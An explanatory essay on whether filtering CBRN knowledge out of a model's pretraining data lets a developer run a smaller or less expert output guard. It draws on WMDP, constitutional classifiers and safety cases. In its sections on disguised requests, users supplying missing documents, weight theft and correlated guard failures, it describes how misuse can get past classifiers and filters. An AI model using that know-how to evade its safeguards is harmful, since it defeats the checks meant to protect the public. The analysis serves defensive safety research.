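# Whether filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data reduces how capable its output guard must be

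## Two safeguards: filtered training data and guard classifiers

A large language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Companies that build the most capable models worry that someone will use them for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One precaution is hazard filtering, which means removing text about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. Another is a guard, a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that can block a request or an answer. Some developers use both, which raises the question of whether filtering the data lets a company use a smaller, cheaper or less expert guard on the model's answers. Guards are often language models too, so we call the model that writes the answers the generator.

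### How filtering keeps knowledge out

A generator gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer collects a very large amount of text and has the model predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct tokens more likely. To predict chemistry textbooks well, the model has to store some chemistry, even though nobody enters the facts directly.

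Dangerous knowledge ends up spread across a model's weights and is difficult to remove afterwards. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, act earlier because methods for "unlearning" a subject after pretraining often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents should remove the facts. Filtering seems to do much less against tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on precise facts.

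To filter the training data, a scorer first rates how harmful each document is. The developer picks a threshold, discards every document that scores above it, and trains the generator from scratch on the rest. The generator has to be trained from scratch because one that has already trained on the discarded documents has already learned from them.

Most of the difficulty lies in the scorer. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried six kinds, from a plain search for listed names to a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about CBRN content. They graded the scorers on artificial documents using F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a scorer flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A perfect F1 is 1. The large prompted model reached 0.96, and a much smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, reached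 0.94. They used the small model to scan the training set because running the large one over all of it would have cost too much.

When they pretrained generators, adding the large model as a second check made the filter worse, and the generator's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly. They guess that this happened because real web documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. This single result is an early sign that the bigger classifier does not always recognise this material better. However, it concerns documents rather than a generator's answers, and the classifiers differed in whether they were prompted or fine-tuned as well as in size.

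O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages to save computing. They first checked pretraining documents against a list of terms typical of the dangerous subject, and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier stage took less than 1% of the computing used to train the generator. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They trained the filtered and unfiltered generators on the same number of tokens, so that any difference between them would reflect which text was removed rather than the amount of training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more recent variant that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents.

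A stricter threshold makes the model safer but less useful, because it removes harmless text along with more of the dangerous text. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. The choice of threshold is also hard to revise. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that filtering yields one model with fixed capabilities, so a developer who wants another version for, say, a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train a second model. Experimental results differ on how much dangerous capability filtering removes.

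### The benchmark behind most of the evidence

Publishing a test of weapons-making knowledge would be irresponsible, so researchers use a proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that a specialist flagged as sensitive.

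Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together in the right sequence. They also ran a small test of whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Before and after unlearning, they gave two models 122 biology questions that they had removed from the public set as too sensitive. Both models scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones each time. This is decent support for the biology part of WMDP, but the test did not cover the other two parts.

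O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model could score that high without knowing any virology. They therefore also report results on 868 questions that three other models could not answer correctly from the options alone, and on 1,076 questions for which the model never sees the options side by side.

WMDP is also limited because it tests recall through multiple-choice questions, so the model replies with a letter and a guard has no written answer to judge. This limit matters more here than in most studies of filtering. A lower WMDP score is evidence about what the generator's weights contain, but not about how easily a guard would spot any dangerous text the generator can still write. The test also doesn't cover a generator that uses tools such as web search, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

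### What a guard does

Developers also train generators to refuse dangerous requests, but disguised requests often get past that training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 artificial disguised requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them, while the model with guards blocked over 95%.

An input guard checks only the user's request, and an output guard checks only the generator's answer. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, which helps when the answer looks harmless on its own.

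In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Sharma, Tong and colleagues combined an input guard with an output guard. They began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then generated many example requests and answers of both kinds, other programs translated and reworded them, and the team fine-tuned the guards on the result. At every token, the output guard estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced both guards with a single exchange classifier. They then arranged guards in a cascade, in which a guard that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious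 ones to a more capable guard.

Blocking the answer is one way to handle a flagged query, and another is to send the query to a less capable model. Anthropic took the second approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A guard produces a score, and someone has to decide what score is too high. Call the score *s* and the threshold *t*. The guard flags an exchange when *s* > *t*, and it can go wrong in two ways:

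- The miss rate is the share of dangerous exchanges with *s* ≤ *t*, which the guard lets through.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges with *s* > *t*, which the guard flags.

Raising *t* lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, and lowering *t* does the reverse. Only a guard that separates the two kinds of exchange better can improve both rates at once. A miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same *t*.

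Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate can flag more harmless exchanges than dangerous ones. Suppose a guard screens a million exchanges, 100 of them dangerous, with a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 dangerous exchanges and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. The traffic figures are invented, but 0.1% is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues tuned their exchange classifier to refuse that share of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues also limited false positives first, then searched for the thresholds that caught the most disguised attempts within those limits. They allowed at most half a percentage point of added false positives on longer WildChat conversations, and somewhat more on two other sets of harmless queries.

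Anthropic adjusted this trade-off across its 2026 releases. It tuned Fable 5's guards cautiously at launch and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests; they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, which blocks some benign work, and cites the model's greater cyber capability as the reason. So at least one developer already sets the strictness of its guards according to the generator's capability. However, a developer can make the same guard stricter without making it more capable, which requires no extra computing but denies harmless users some answers.

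### Two meanings of a capable guard

A guard's "capability" can mean its size or its knowledge of the subject. Size is roughly the number of weights, which largely determines how much computation each check takes. Knowledge is how well the guard can distinguish, for instance, dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. This knowledge comes partly from the pretraining of the guard's base model and partly from the labelled examples the guard is later trained on.

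Sharma and colleagues varied these more or less separately. They first built guards from models of five sizes with the same guard-training data, and the larger ones caught more at a fixed false positive rate. Then they varied the amount of training data for one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the guards trained on more data also caught more. But larger models tend to retain more from pretraining, so the first experiment probably changed knowledge along with size. The extra examples in the second taught the guard about disguises as well as chemistry.

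Some guards are activation probes, very small classifiers that read the generator's internal states instead of its text, so they draw on whatever the generator has learned. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, probes performed about as well as small fine-tuned guards and required negligible computation.

An operator who filters the generator's training data can still build the guard from an unfiltered model. This poses little danger, since the guard outputs only a score and doesn't write answers. A "less capable" guard could therefore mean a small model with expert training or a large one with no special training. The savings would differ because most of the running cost depends on the guard's size.

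### Where a guard can be enforced

A guard helps only if the traffic has to pass through it. When a company hosts the generator, requests go to its servers and it decides what checks to run. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's current top models as one underlying model under two names. The version open to everyone has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and people must apply to use the other.

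Open-weight models are different because anyone can download the weights and run them without a guard. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI about the O'Brien experiments it led, notes that refusals and input filters have a chance of working only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for these open-weight models, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but cannot add protections or revoke access after release. Some deployers will need their own safeguards to match those OpenAI runs on its hosted products.

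The question still applies to open-weight models. According to OpenAI, people can run the gpt-oss models on their own infrastructure or through hosting providers. A hosting provider, like any other operator, has a generator that somebody else has already filtered, and it has to choose and pay for a guard. A person running the weights at home isn't required to use a guard, so there is no required guard that filtering could make smaller.

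### The exact question

Suppose a company hosts two generators for the same users, and they differ only in whether their training data went through hazard filtering. The company accepts the same remaining risk of serious harm and the same false positive rate from each. Can the filtered generator's output guard be smaller, or know less about the subject, than the unfiltered generator's, and if so, by how much? Input guards and exchange classifiers also matter here because they may do work that the output guard would otherwise do.

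Filtering is supposed to lower the generator's capability ceiling, the most useful dangerous answer it can produce when deployed. That includes answers it produces with any search tools or documents the company lets it use, so the ceiling can be higher than a test of memory suggests.

Whether filtering is worth doing is a separate question from whether it reduces how capable the guard must be. A developer might filter because it plans to release the model's weights or fears that someone will steal them, and a guard would not help in either case. Its hosted version might still need the same guard. Another developer might find that filtering allows a smaller guard but decide not to filter because doing so removes biology that its customers want.

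## The case that a filtered model needs a less capable output guard

An output guard only has to recognise what its generator can write. If hazard filtering leaves the generator unable to write expert advice about a weapon, the guard doesn't need to recognise such advice. On this view, a developer pays once to filter the training data and then spends less on screening each answer. The argument depends on several separate claims about generators, guards and users.

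### Six premises

A developer who wants to filter the data and then run a weaker guard needs all of these to be at least roughly true:

1. Hazard filtering lowers the generator's capability ceiling by a useful amount. (See "How much dangerous capability filtering removes".)
2. Expert content is harder to recognise than crude output, so a guard that meets only crude output can be smaller or know less about the subject. (See "Whether crude dangerous content is easier to recognise than expert content".)
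3. Disguise doesn't cancel that gain. Crude output remains easier to recognise than expert content when users try to hide what they are asking for. (See "What disguised requests and answers demand of a guard".)
4. The ceiling holds in deployment, where the generator may have search tools, users' documents or further training. (See "When the filtered model regains the knowledge".)
5. The crude output that remains is still worth catching. Otherwise the developer could drop the guard for this hazard instead of shrinking it. (See "Whether the remainder needs a special guard", below.)
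6. A smaller guard saves enough money to matter. (See "How much money a smaller guard would save".)

Lock-picking illustrates why a guard might need expertise. Almost any classifier could flag an answer that explains how to break into a neighbour's house. But an answer about the manufacturing tolerances of one brand of lock reads like ordinary engineering, and only a guard with detailed knowledge of locks could detect that it would help a burglar. If filtering removed that knowledge from the generator, the generator could still give simple advice such as trying the back door, but the guard would no longer need a locksmith's knowledge.

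An input guard faces the same requests after filtering as before, at least until people learn that the generator can't help. Any reduction in the capability a guard needs must therefore come from the output guard, or from the part of an exchange classifier's work that concerns the answer.

### Where the argument comes from

No published work seems to set out the whole argument. Its premises come from claims that researchers and companies made separately, often while discussing something else.

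O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering suits open-weight models because even a fully jailbroken model, meaning one whose safety training a user has defeated, is "unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". The remark supports the first premise but doesn't address how hard the model's answers are to recognise. Stephen Casper, who co-led the experiments, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. This overstates the team's results, since further training on the removed subject did raise the filtered models' scores, though not to the level of the unfiltered model.

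The idea that one safeguard can reduce the need for another also appears in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The report suggests that a model with stronger behavioural training might need fewer restrictions on who can use it. It is more cautious about filtering, which it recommends combining with other measures, and it calls for research into which harmful outputs filtering can prevent alone. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, classes filtering as a safeguard on the model and monitoring as a safeguard on its deployment.

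Anthropic's release of its Claude 4 models is a partial precedent for matching safeguards to a model's capability. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers for CBRN content because it had not established that the model was safely below a dangerous level of capability. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if further tests showed that the model was below that level. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under a lower safety standard. The required safeguards therefore depended on how capable each model might be, but Sonnet 4 was less capable in general, and hazard filtering was not the reason for the different treatment.

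The precedent is also all-or-nothing, because under a policy of this kind a model either needs the stronger protections or doesn't. Filtering could remove the requirement for special classifiers altogether if it takes the model clearly below the threshold, but the requirement stays the same if filtering only reduces the model's dangerous capabilities and leaves it above the threshold. Such a policy has no obvious place for a guard that is somewhat weaker because its generator is somewhat less dangerous.

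The closest published statement also omits the middle position. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes that a company remove biology data, particularly on virology and synthetic biology, and then check that the resulting model is weak at biology. According to the post, this is sufficient against bioterrorism if the company doesn't need any model that answers biology questions.

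If some customers need biology, the company would fine-tune the filtered model on the removed data and offer the result through a separate access point. Users there would pass identity checks and pay perhaps five times as much. Several monitoring models would screen their queries and the model's answers, and human experts would audit the most suspicious queries. Only this traffic would need the strong guard, and its users would pay for the screening. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a similar split, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users.

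Redwood Research doesn't extend the proposal to hacking because it expects that a company's main model will inevitably be capable of cybercrime, so monitoring would have to cover that model too. The argument therefore applies only to subjects that a developer can remove from the training data without ruining the product, and biology is a more plausible candidate than programming.

### Easier recognition and cheaper misses

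The claim that a filtered generator needs a less capable guard can mean two things. One is that dangerous exchanges become easier to recognize, so at the same false positive rate, a small guard on the filtered generator would catch as large a share of them as a big guard on the unfiltered one. The other is that each miss does less harm, so the company can tolerate a higher miss rate. In that case, the small guard may be no better at catching dangerous exchanges than it would have been on the unfiltered generator.

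The claim that a filtered model's dangerous answers are easier to recognize needs different evidence from the claim that the answers a guard misses do less harm. To test the first claim, a researcher would collect answers from a filtered and an unfiltered generator and run guards of several sizes over both sets. Low WMDP scores can't settle that claim. They bear more directly on the second, since a generator that lacks dangerous knowledge can reveal less of it when the guard fails.

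The claim that the guard's misses do less harm holds even if the second premise is false and crude content is as hard to recognise as expert content. A filtered generator's answers would still be less useful to an attacker, so the company could still accept more misses. But both claims fail if filtering barely reduces how much the generator can help an attacker, or if the generator regains the knowledge through its tools.

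Wrong answers are another reason to treat the claims separately. A filtered generator may still answer a dangerous question with text that reads like expert advice but is mistaken. This text could be as hard for a guard to judge as correct advice, so recognition would be no easier. But an attacker would gain little if the guard let it through, and honest users would lose nothing if the guard blocked it.

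### A worked example of cheaper misses

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a generator trained on unfiltered data, and another 1,000 from one trained on filtered data. Without a guard, 600 attempts on the unfiltered generator would yield something useful, compared with 60 on the filtered one.

| | Unfiltered generator | Filtered generator |
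|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that would yield something useful | 60% | 6% |
| Useful answers before the guard acts | 600 | 60 |
| Guard's miss rate | 1% | 10% |
| Useful answers that reach users | 6 | 6 |

If *N* is the number of attempts, *u* the share that would produce a useful answer, and *m* the share of those answers the guard misses, the expected number of harmful answers that get through is *N* × *u* × *m*. If filtering cuts *u* to a tenth, *m* can rise tenfold without changing that number, even if the filtered model's answers are no easier to recognise.

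The example makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- Each useful answer does equal harm. If the filtered generator's few useful answers are also less useful, the company could tolerate an even higher miss rate. If they come mostly from users who supply expert documents of their own, they could be as harmful as anything the unfiltered generator writes.
- The guard misses useful answers at the stated rate. A guard might miss 10% of dangerous exchanges overall but half of the useful ones, because those are the hardest to recognise. Then 30 useful answers would get through instead of 6.
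- People make the same number of attempts on both generators. Failure might lead them to give up or to try many more times.
- Filtering cuts useful answers tenfold. Measured effects vary a great deal, from the modest drop in WMDP scores that Chen and colleagues found to the drop almost to chance that O'Brien and colleagues found, and neither measures useful answers directly.

The calculation also gives only the miss rate that the company could accept. Experiments would have to measure how much smaller a guard with a 10% miss rate could be than one with a 1% miss rate. The company might instead prefer to keep the same guard and raise the threshold, so that it flags fewer harmless exchanges, or to change nothing and benefit from the lower risk.

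### When an attacker needs many answers

Building a weapon probably takes many answers, so counting single answers may be the wrong way to measure harm. Redwood Research assumes that a group of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of queries, equivalent to many hours of expert advice. If so, a company could stop them by catching a single query, provided that it bans the user and reports them to the authorities.

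A very unreliable guard can look acceptable when an attacker needs many queries. In Redwood Research's illustration, an attacker needs 100 queries, and the guard has a 5% chance of catching each dangerous one, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If filtering made each answer so much less useful that the attacker needed 200 queries, a guard that caught about 2.5% of them would do equally well. Redwood's post does not extend the example to filtering, but the result follows from the same formula. It is another version of the claim that filtering makes each miss less harmful.

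The result depends heavily on the number of queries. With a 5% chance of being caught on each query, an attacker who needs only 10 answers is caught about 40% of the time. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few really good answers might be enough, for instance if the model had excellent high-level ideas, but considers this less likely. Filtering could help here, since a model whose best answers are limited should be unable to give answers that good. A developer who has filtered the data therefore has somewhat more reason to assume that an attacker needs many queries.

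The formula also treats each check as independent, but a disguise that gets past a guard once will probably get past it again. A guard that sees 100 queries may therefore have far fewer than 100 independent chances to catch an attacker. Redwood Research's plan is meant to reduce this problem by using several different monitoring models and by banning people before they can experiment for long. The formula alone doesn't justify relying on a single small guard to stop a determined attacker.

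### Whether the remainder needs a special guard

If a filtered generator can provide no more than a web search, it is unclear why the company should run a special guard for that hazard at all. This conclusion is stronger than the original argument's, and its reasoning is simpler.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give a formula that makes the reasoning precise. They estimate the yearly risk in a given situation as

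*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause large-scale harm, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The risk that a model adds, its uplift, is *R* with the guarded model available minus *R* with no model available. In this formula, safeguards such as classifiers work by wasting the attacker's time, so that reaching any given chance of success takes longer.

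Filtering is not among the safeguards in their example, but it fits the formula because it lowers *p*(*t*) before any guard acts. If *p*(*t*) is no higher with the unguarded filtered model than with no model, the uplift can't be above zero however weak the guard is, so a special guard would have no added risk to remove.

Their method also shows how a developer could overlook the benefit of filtering. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer grades each answer they get from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. A filtered generator's best answer would score 1 even if it were useless to an attacker. The developer would have to account for filtering separately when estimating what the unguarded model can do.

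An inability argument claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), it must show that the system would be safe even if the developer removed every restriction. The system must fail at tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, even after fine-tuning on them, and must remain unable to do them throughout deployment. This is much harder to establish than a low score on a multiple-choice test. Clymer and colleagues assume that their hypothetical model has already failed to meet this standard, which is why it needs safeguards.

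*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments early on and then lose them as models grow more capable. Filtering is meant to keep the argument available for one subject while the model improves at everything else. O'Brien and colleagues present their work partly as progress towards inability arguments for closed-weight models. But the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a model may put together a dangerous capability from pieces of harmless knowledge that no filter would remove.

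Some developers already act on a version of this conclusion. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, even though users can often remove any classifier that comes with them. The institute's experiments on protein models found that filtering worked but might not withstand fine-tuning.

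Web search is a reasonable baseline for judging how much a model helps, but it can easily understate that help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a model finds dangerous text with a search tool, a person could have used the same tool, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for the many hours of advice that Redwood Research worries about, because a generator that can explain, combine and troubleshoot what it finds may help someone who couldn't have made sense of the same pages alone.

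Similarly, the strong guards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 target extended help that goes beyond what people could already do without language models. They don't aim to block single pieces of commonly available information, although they may do so incidentally. If a filtered generator could produce only that kind of information, even a guard following this policy would have almost nothing to block.

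The case for a *smaller* special guard therefore applies only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the remaining output is useful enough to be worth catching but crude enough for a weaker guard to recognise. A developer may still want to catch cruder material, because it can't be sure that its tests found the true capability ceiling, and a smaller guard gives some protection if they didn't. Flagged exchanges can also reveal who is trying to build a weapon, which is valuable even when the generator gives that person nothing useful.

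### What ordinary moderation still has to catch

A developer that dropped the special guard would still need other screening, because hazard filtering removes only one subject. A generator that knows no virology can still help with fraud, harassment or hacking. The removed subject needs some safeguards too. Even Anthropic's lower standard, which it applied to Sonnet 4, includes training the model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests.

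Filtering also does little to reduce a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that neither rudeness nor a readiness to comply with harmful requests depends on facts that a filter could remove. A generator that doesn't know the subject may therefore comply and make something up, and bad instructions for handling chemicals can injure the person who follows them.

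Many operators would therefore keep a general moderation classifier running on every answer, whatever they filtered from the training data. Switching off a separate weapons guard could save its whole running cost, but if one classifier handles weapons along with everything else, removing weapons from its list may not make it any smaller.

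## The case that the guard must stay strong, and the case that a strong guard makes filtering unnecessary

Two arguments favour a strong guard over a smaller one. The first is that the hard part of a guard's work comes from what users do, which filtering doesn't change. The second is from Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and thinks good classifiers leave little reason to filter text about chemical and biological weapons out of training data.

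### What users can still ask, disguise and bring

People using a filtered generator can ask the same questions as before, word them just as deceptively and paste in the same documents. If these inputs determine how capable the guard must be, filtering doesn't reduce the capability it needs.

Biology is probably the best example. Anthropic notes in its explanation of Fable 5's guards that harmless and harmful research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Honest biologists will keep asking about vaccines and venoms no matter what the developer removes from the training data, so a guard that judges requests still has to tell them apart from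 attackers.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. An attacker who already has the relevant papers mainly needs a generator that reads and reasons well, and filtering isn't meant to remove those abilities.

Recent tests suggest that experts get much of their help from such abilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature review and computational analysis, but a poor judge of which ideas were new. The quoted results include no comparison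 with a filtered model, so we can't tell from them how much of this help would survive filtering.

How much filtering helps also depends on the type of attacker. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card for that model, distinguishes people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon from well-resourced teams trying to develop a new one. Filtering seems better suited to the first threat. No document describes a weapon that nobody has invented, so a filter could remove only some of the background knowledge needed to develop it. If the guard also has to stop expert teams, it may need to stay strong even when the training data is filtered.

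This objection is convincing for input guards but less so for output guards. A disguised request does harm only if the answer helps, and a generator that doesn't know the subject will often give a vague or mistaken answer. An output guard could let a harmless answer about vaccines through without working out why the user asked. How far the objection applies to output guards therefore depends on how often attackers bring enough material to get a useful answer. Exchange classifiers fall somewhere in between. (See "What disguised requests and answers demand of a guard".)

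### Jerry Wei's case for relying on classifiers

In 2026 Wei explained on X why Anthropic, after looking into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons, decided against it. Wei granted that if a model knew very little about a dangerous subject, the company wouldn't have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights, an advantage that other safeguards mostly lack.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly about these weapons, the effect on the model's capabilities in the area was fairly small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists. Wei wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

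Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Wei said Anthropic had also tried to filter data of this kind, without specifying what the data was, and still lacked enough assurance against misuse. Classifiers, by contrast, gave strong protection, could cover different threats and were easy to update when someone found a new jailbreak. Wei limited the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons, and thought filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

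Wei's statement is useful because few people at leading companies have discussed such results in public, but it is hard to weigh because it gives no figures. Anthropic had published the more encouraging experiments by Chen and colleagues in August 2025, and people discussing Wei's statement asked what had changed. One suggested that stronger models can infer what a filter has removed. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that, at least among small models, filtering became more effective as the models grew. It also reports that removing individual tokens preserved more harmless knowledge than removing whole documents, which gives some reason to doubt that effective filtering must harm science as much as Wei feared.

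Wei's claim about updates has better support. In summer 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier with expert advice, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic also reports that between 20 April and 11 September 2026 it offered rewards for defeating three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. A developer that found a gap in its pretraining filter would have to train the generator again to close it properly, which could take far longer and cost far more than updating a classifier.

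However, strong guards hinder scientific research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Even after the August update, it said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. But a company can relax a guard for scientists it has vetted, whereas a filtered model lacks the knowledge no matter who uses it.

### Whether monitoring makes the filter redundant

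A commenter on Wei's statement made a stronger version of the point about tools. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge, harmed nothing else and withstood every attempt to restore the knowledge by further training, the generator could still find the information on the web and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the generator not to do so or monitor it while it works. The commenter concluded that a developer that can do either doesn't need the filter.

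Whether a strong guard makes filtering unnecessary depends on what the developer monitors. A monitor that checks only the generator's searches and retrieved pages will miss an answer that a generator trained on unfiltered data gives from memory. Filtering would cover that case. It becomes redundant only if the monitor also checks the answers almost perfectly.

If the guard is imperfect, the filter's value depends on whether it stops the people the guard misses. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people seek dangerous help, a guard alone would stop 95% of them, and a filter alone would stop 90%.

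| Safeguards | People who get useful help |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 50 |
| Both, if the filter stops 90% of those who get past the guard | 5 |
| Both, if the filter stops 50% of those who get past the guard | 25 |
| Both, if the filter stops none of those who get past the guard | 50 |

The second row assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is probably too optimistic, because someone skilled enough to disguise a request is also more likely to bring expert documents. But the commenter's conclusion holds only if something close to the last row is true, and the argument doesn't establish that.

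Guards can also fail for reasons unrelated to their capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and chat with its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged.

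Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So the failure probably did little harm, but Anthropic said it made other undiscovered failures more likely. A more capable classifier would have been off too, but filtering would still have limited what the models could tell the contractors.

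An attacker can also avoid a guard by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance through such theft. Filtering would reduce the dangerous knowledge in the stolen weights, although a state with that much skill could probably retrain the model on the missing literature.

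These examples support having a filter, but they aren't evidence against pairing it with a small guard, because the guard's size doesn't affect how well the filter works when the guard is off. A small guard becomes a problem when the filter fails, for instance because a user has supplied the missing knowledge. The guard is then the only one of the two safeguards left, and it may face expert content that the developer didn't choose it to recognise.

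### Kyle O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replied to Wei in a personal capacity. O'Brien welcomed the account but thought that the community needed more evidence before becoming more or less favourable to filtering, and asked:

- How did the loss of dangerous capability compare with the loss of neighbouring knowledge that has legitimate uses?
- Did Anthropic use a simple list of forbidden terms or a filter with several stages?
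- If the filter damaged harmless knowledge, did Anthropic try to repair it by fine-tuning on more safe data?
- Did it replace the discarded documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
- Did the tests consist of textbook questions, or of tasks designed by experts in which the model acts as an agent?
- Did Anthropic run these experiments or extrapolate from simpler ones?

O'Brien's team replaced the discarded documents with extra general biology, which prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't replace the documents it removed, or replaced them with unrelated text, its results may overstate how much filtering has to harm a model's knowledge of science.

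The question about tests could count against O'Brien's own results, since filtering may lower a model's WMDP score much more than its ability to carry out a long task with tools. Wei could therefore be right that filtering had a small effect on the capabilities Anthropic cares about, even if O'Brien is right about recall.

Small experiments could settle some of this. Another participant estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, which is trivial for a large company. Measuring how the effect changes with scale costs more. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study this but lacked the computing power.

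O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid much of the harm to science. Only a fairly small group of scientists may need the dangerous knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A company could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions. The first would go through the usual final training and serve more than 99% of users, perhaps with knowledge up to the first year of a PhD. The second would train further on the removed text and other sensitive data, and only registered specialists could use it.

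This resembles Redwood Research's proposal for separate access points. It also avoids most of the cost of training two models, because both versions would share the most expensive stage. Anthropic raises that cost as an objection to filtering. It relies on a filtered model being able to learn the subject later, which is a weakness when an attacker does the teaching but useful here.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested another way to get both versions from one training run. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a group of extra neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology group, not the general weights. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, a single run yields 16 possible versions.

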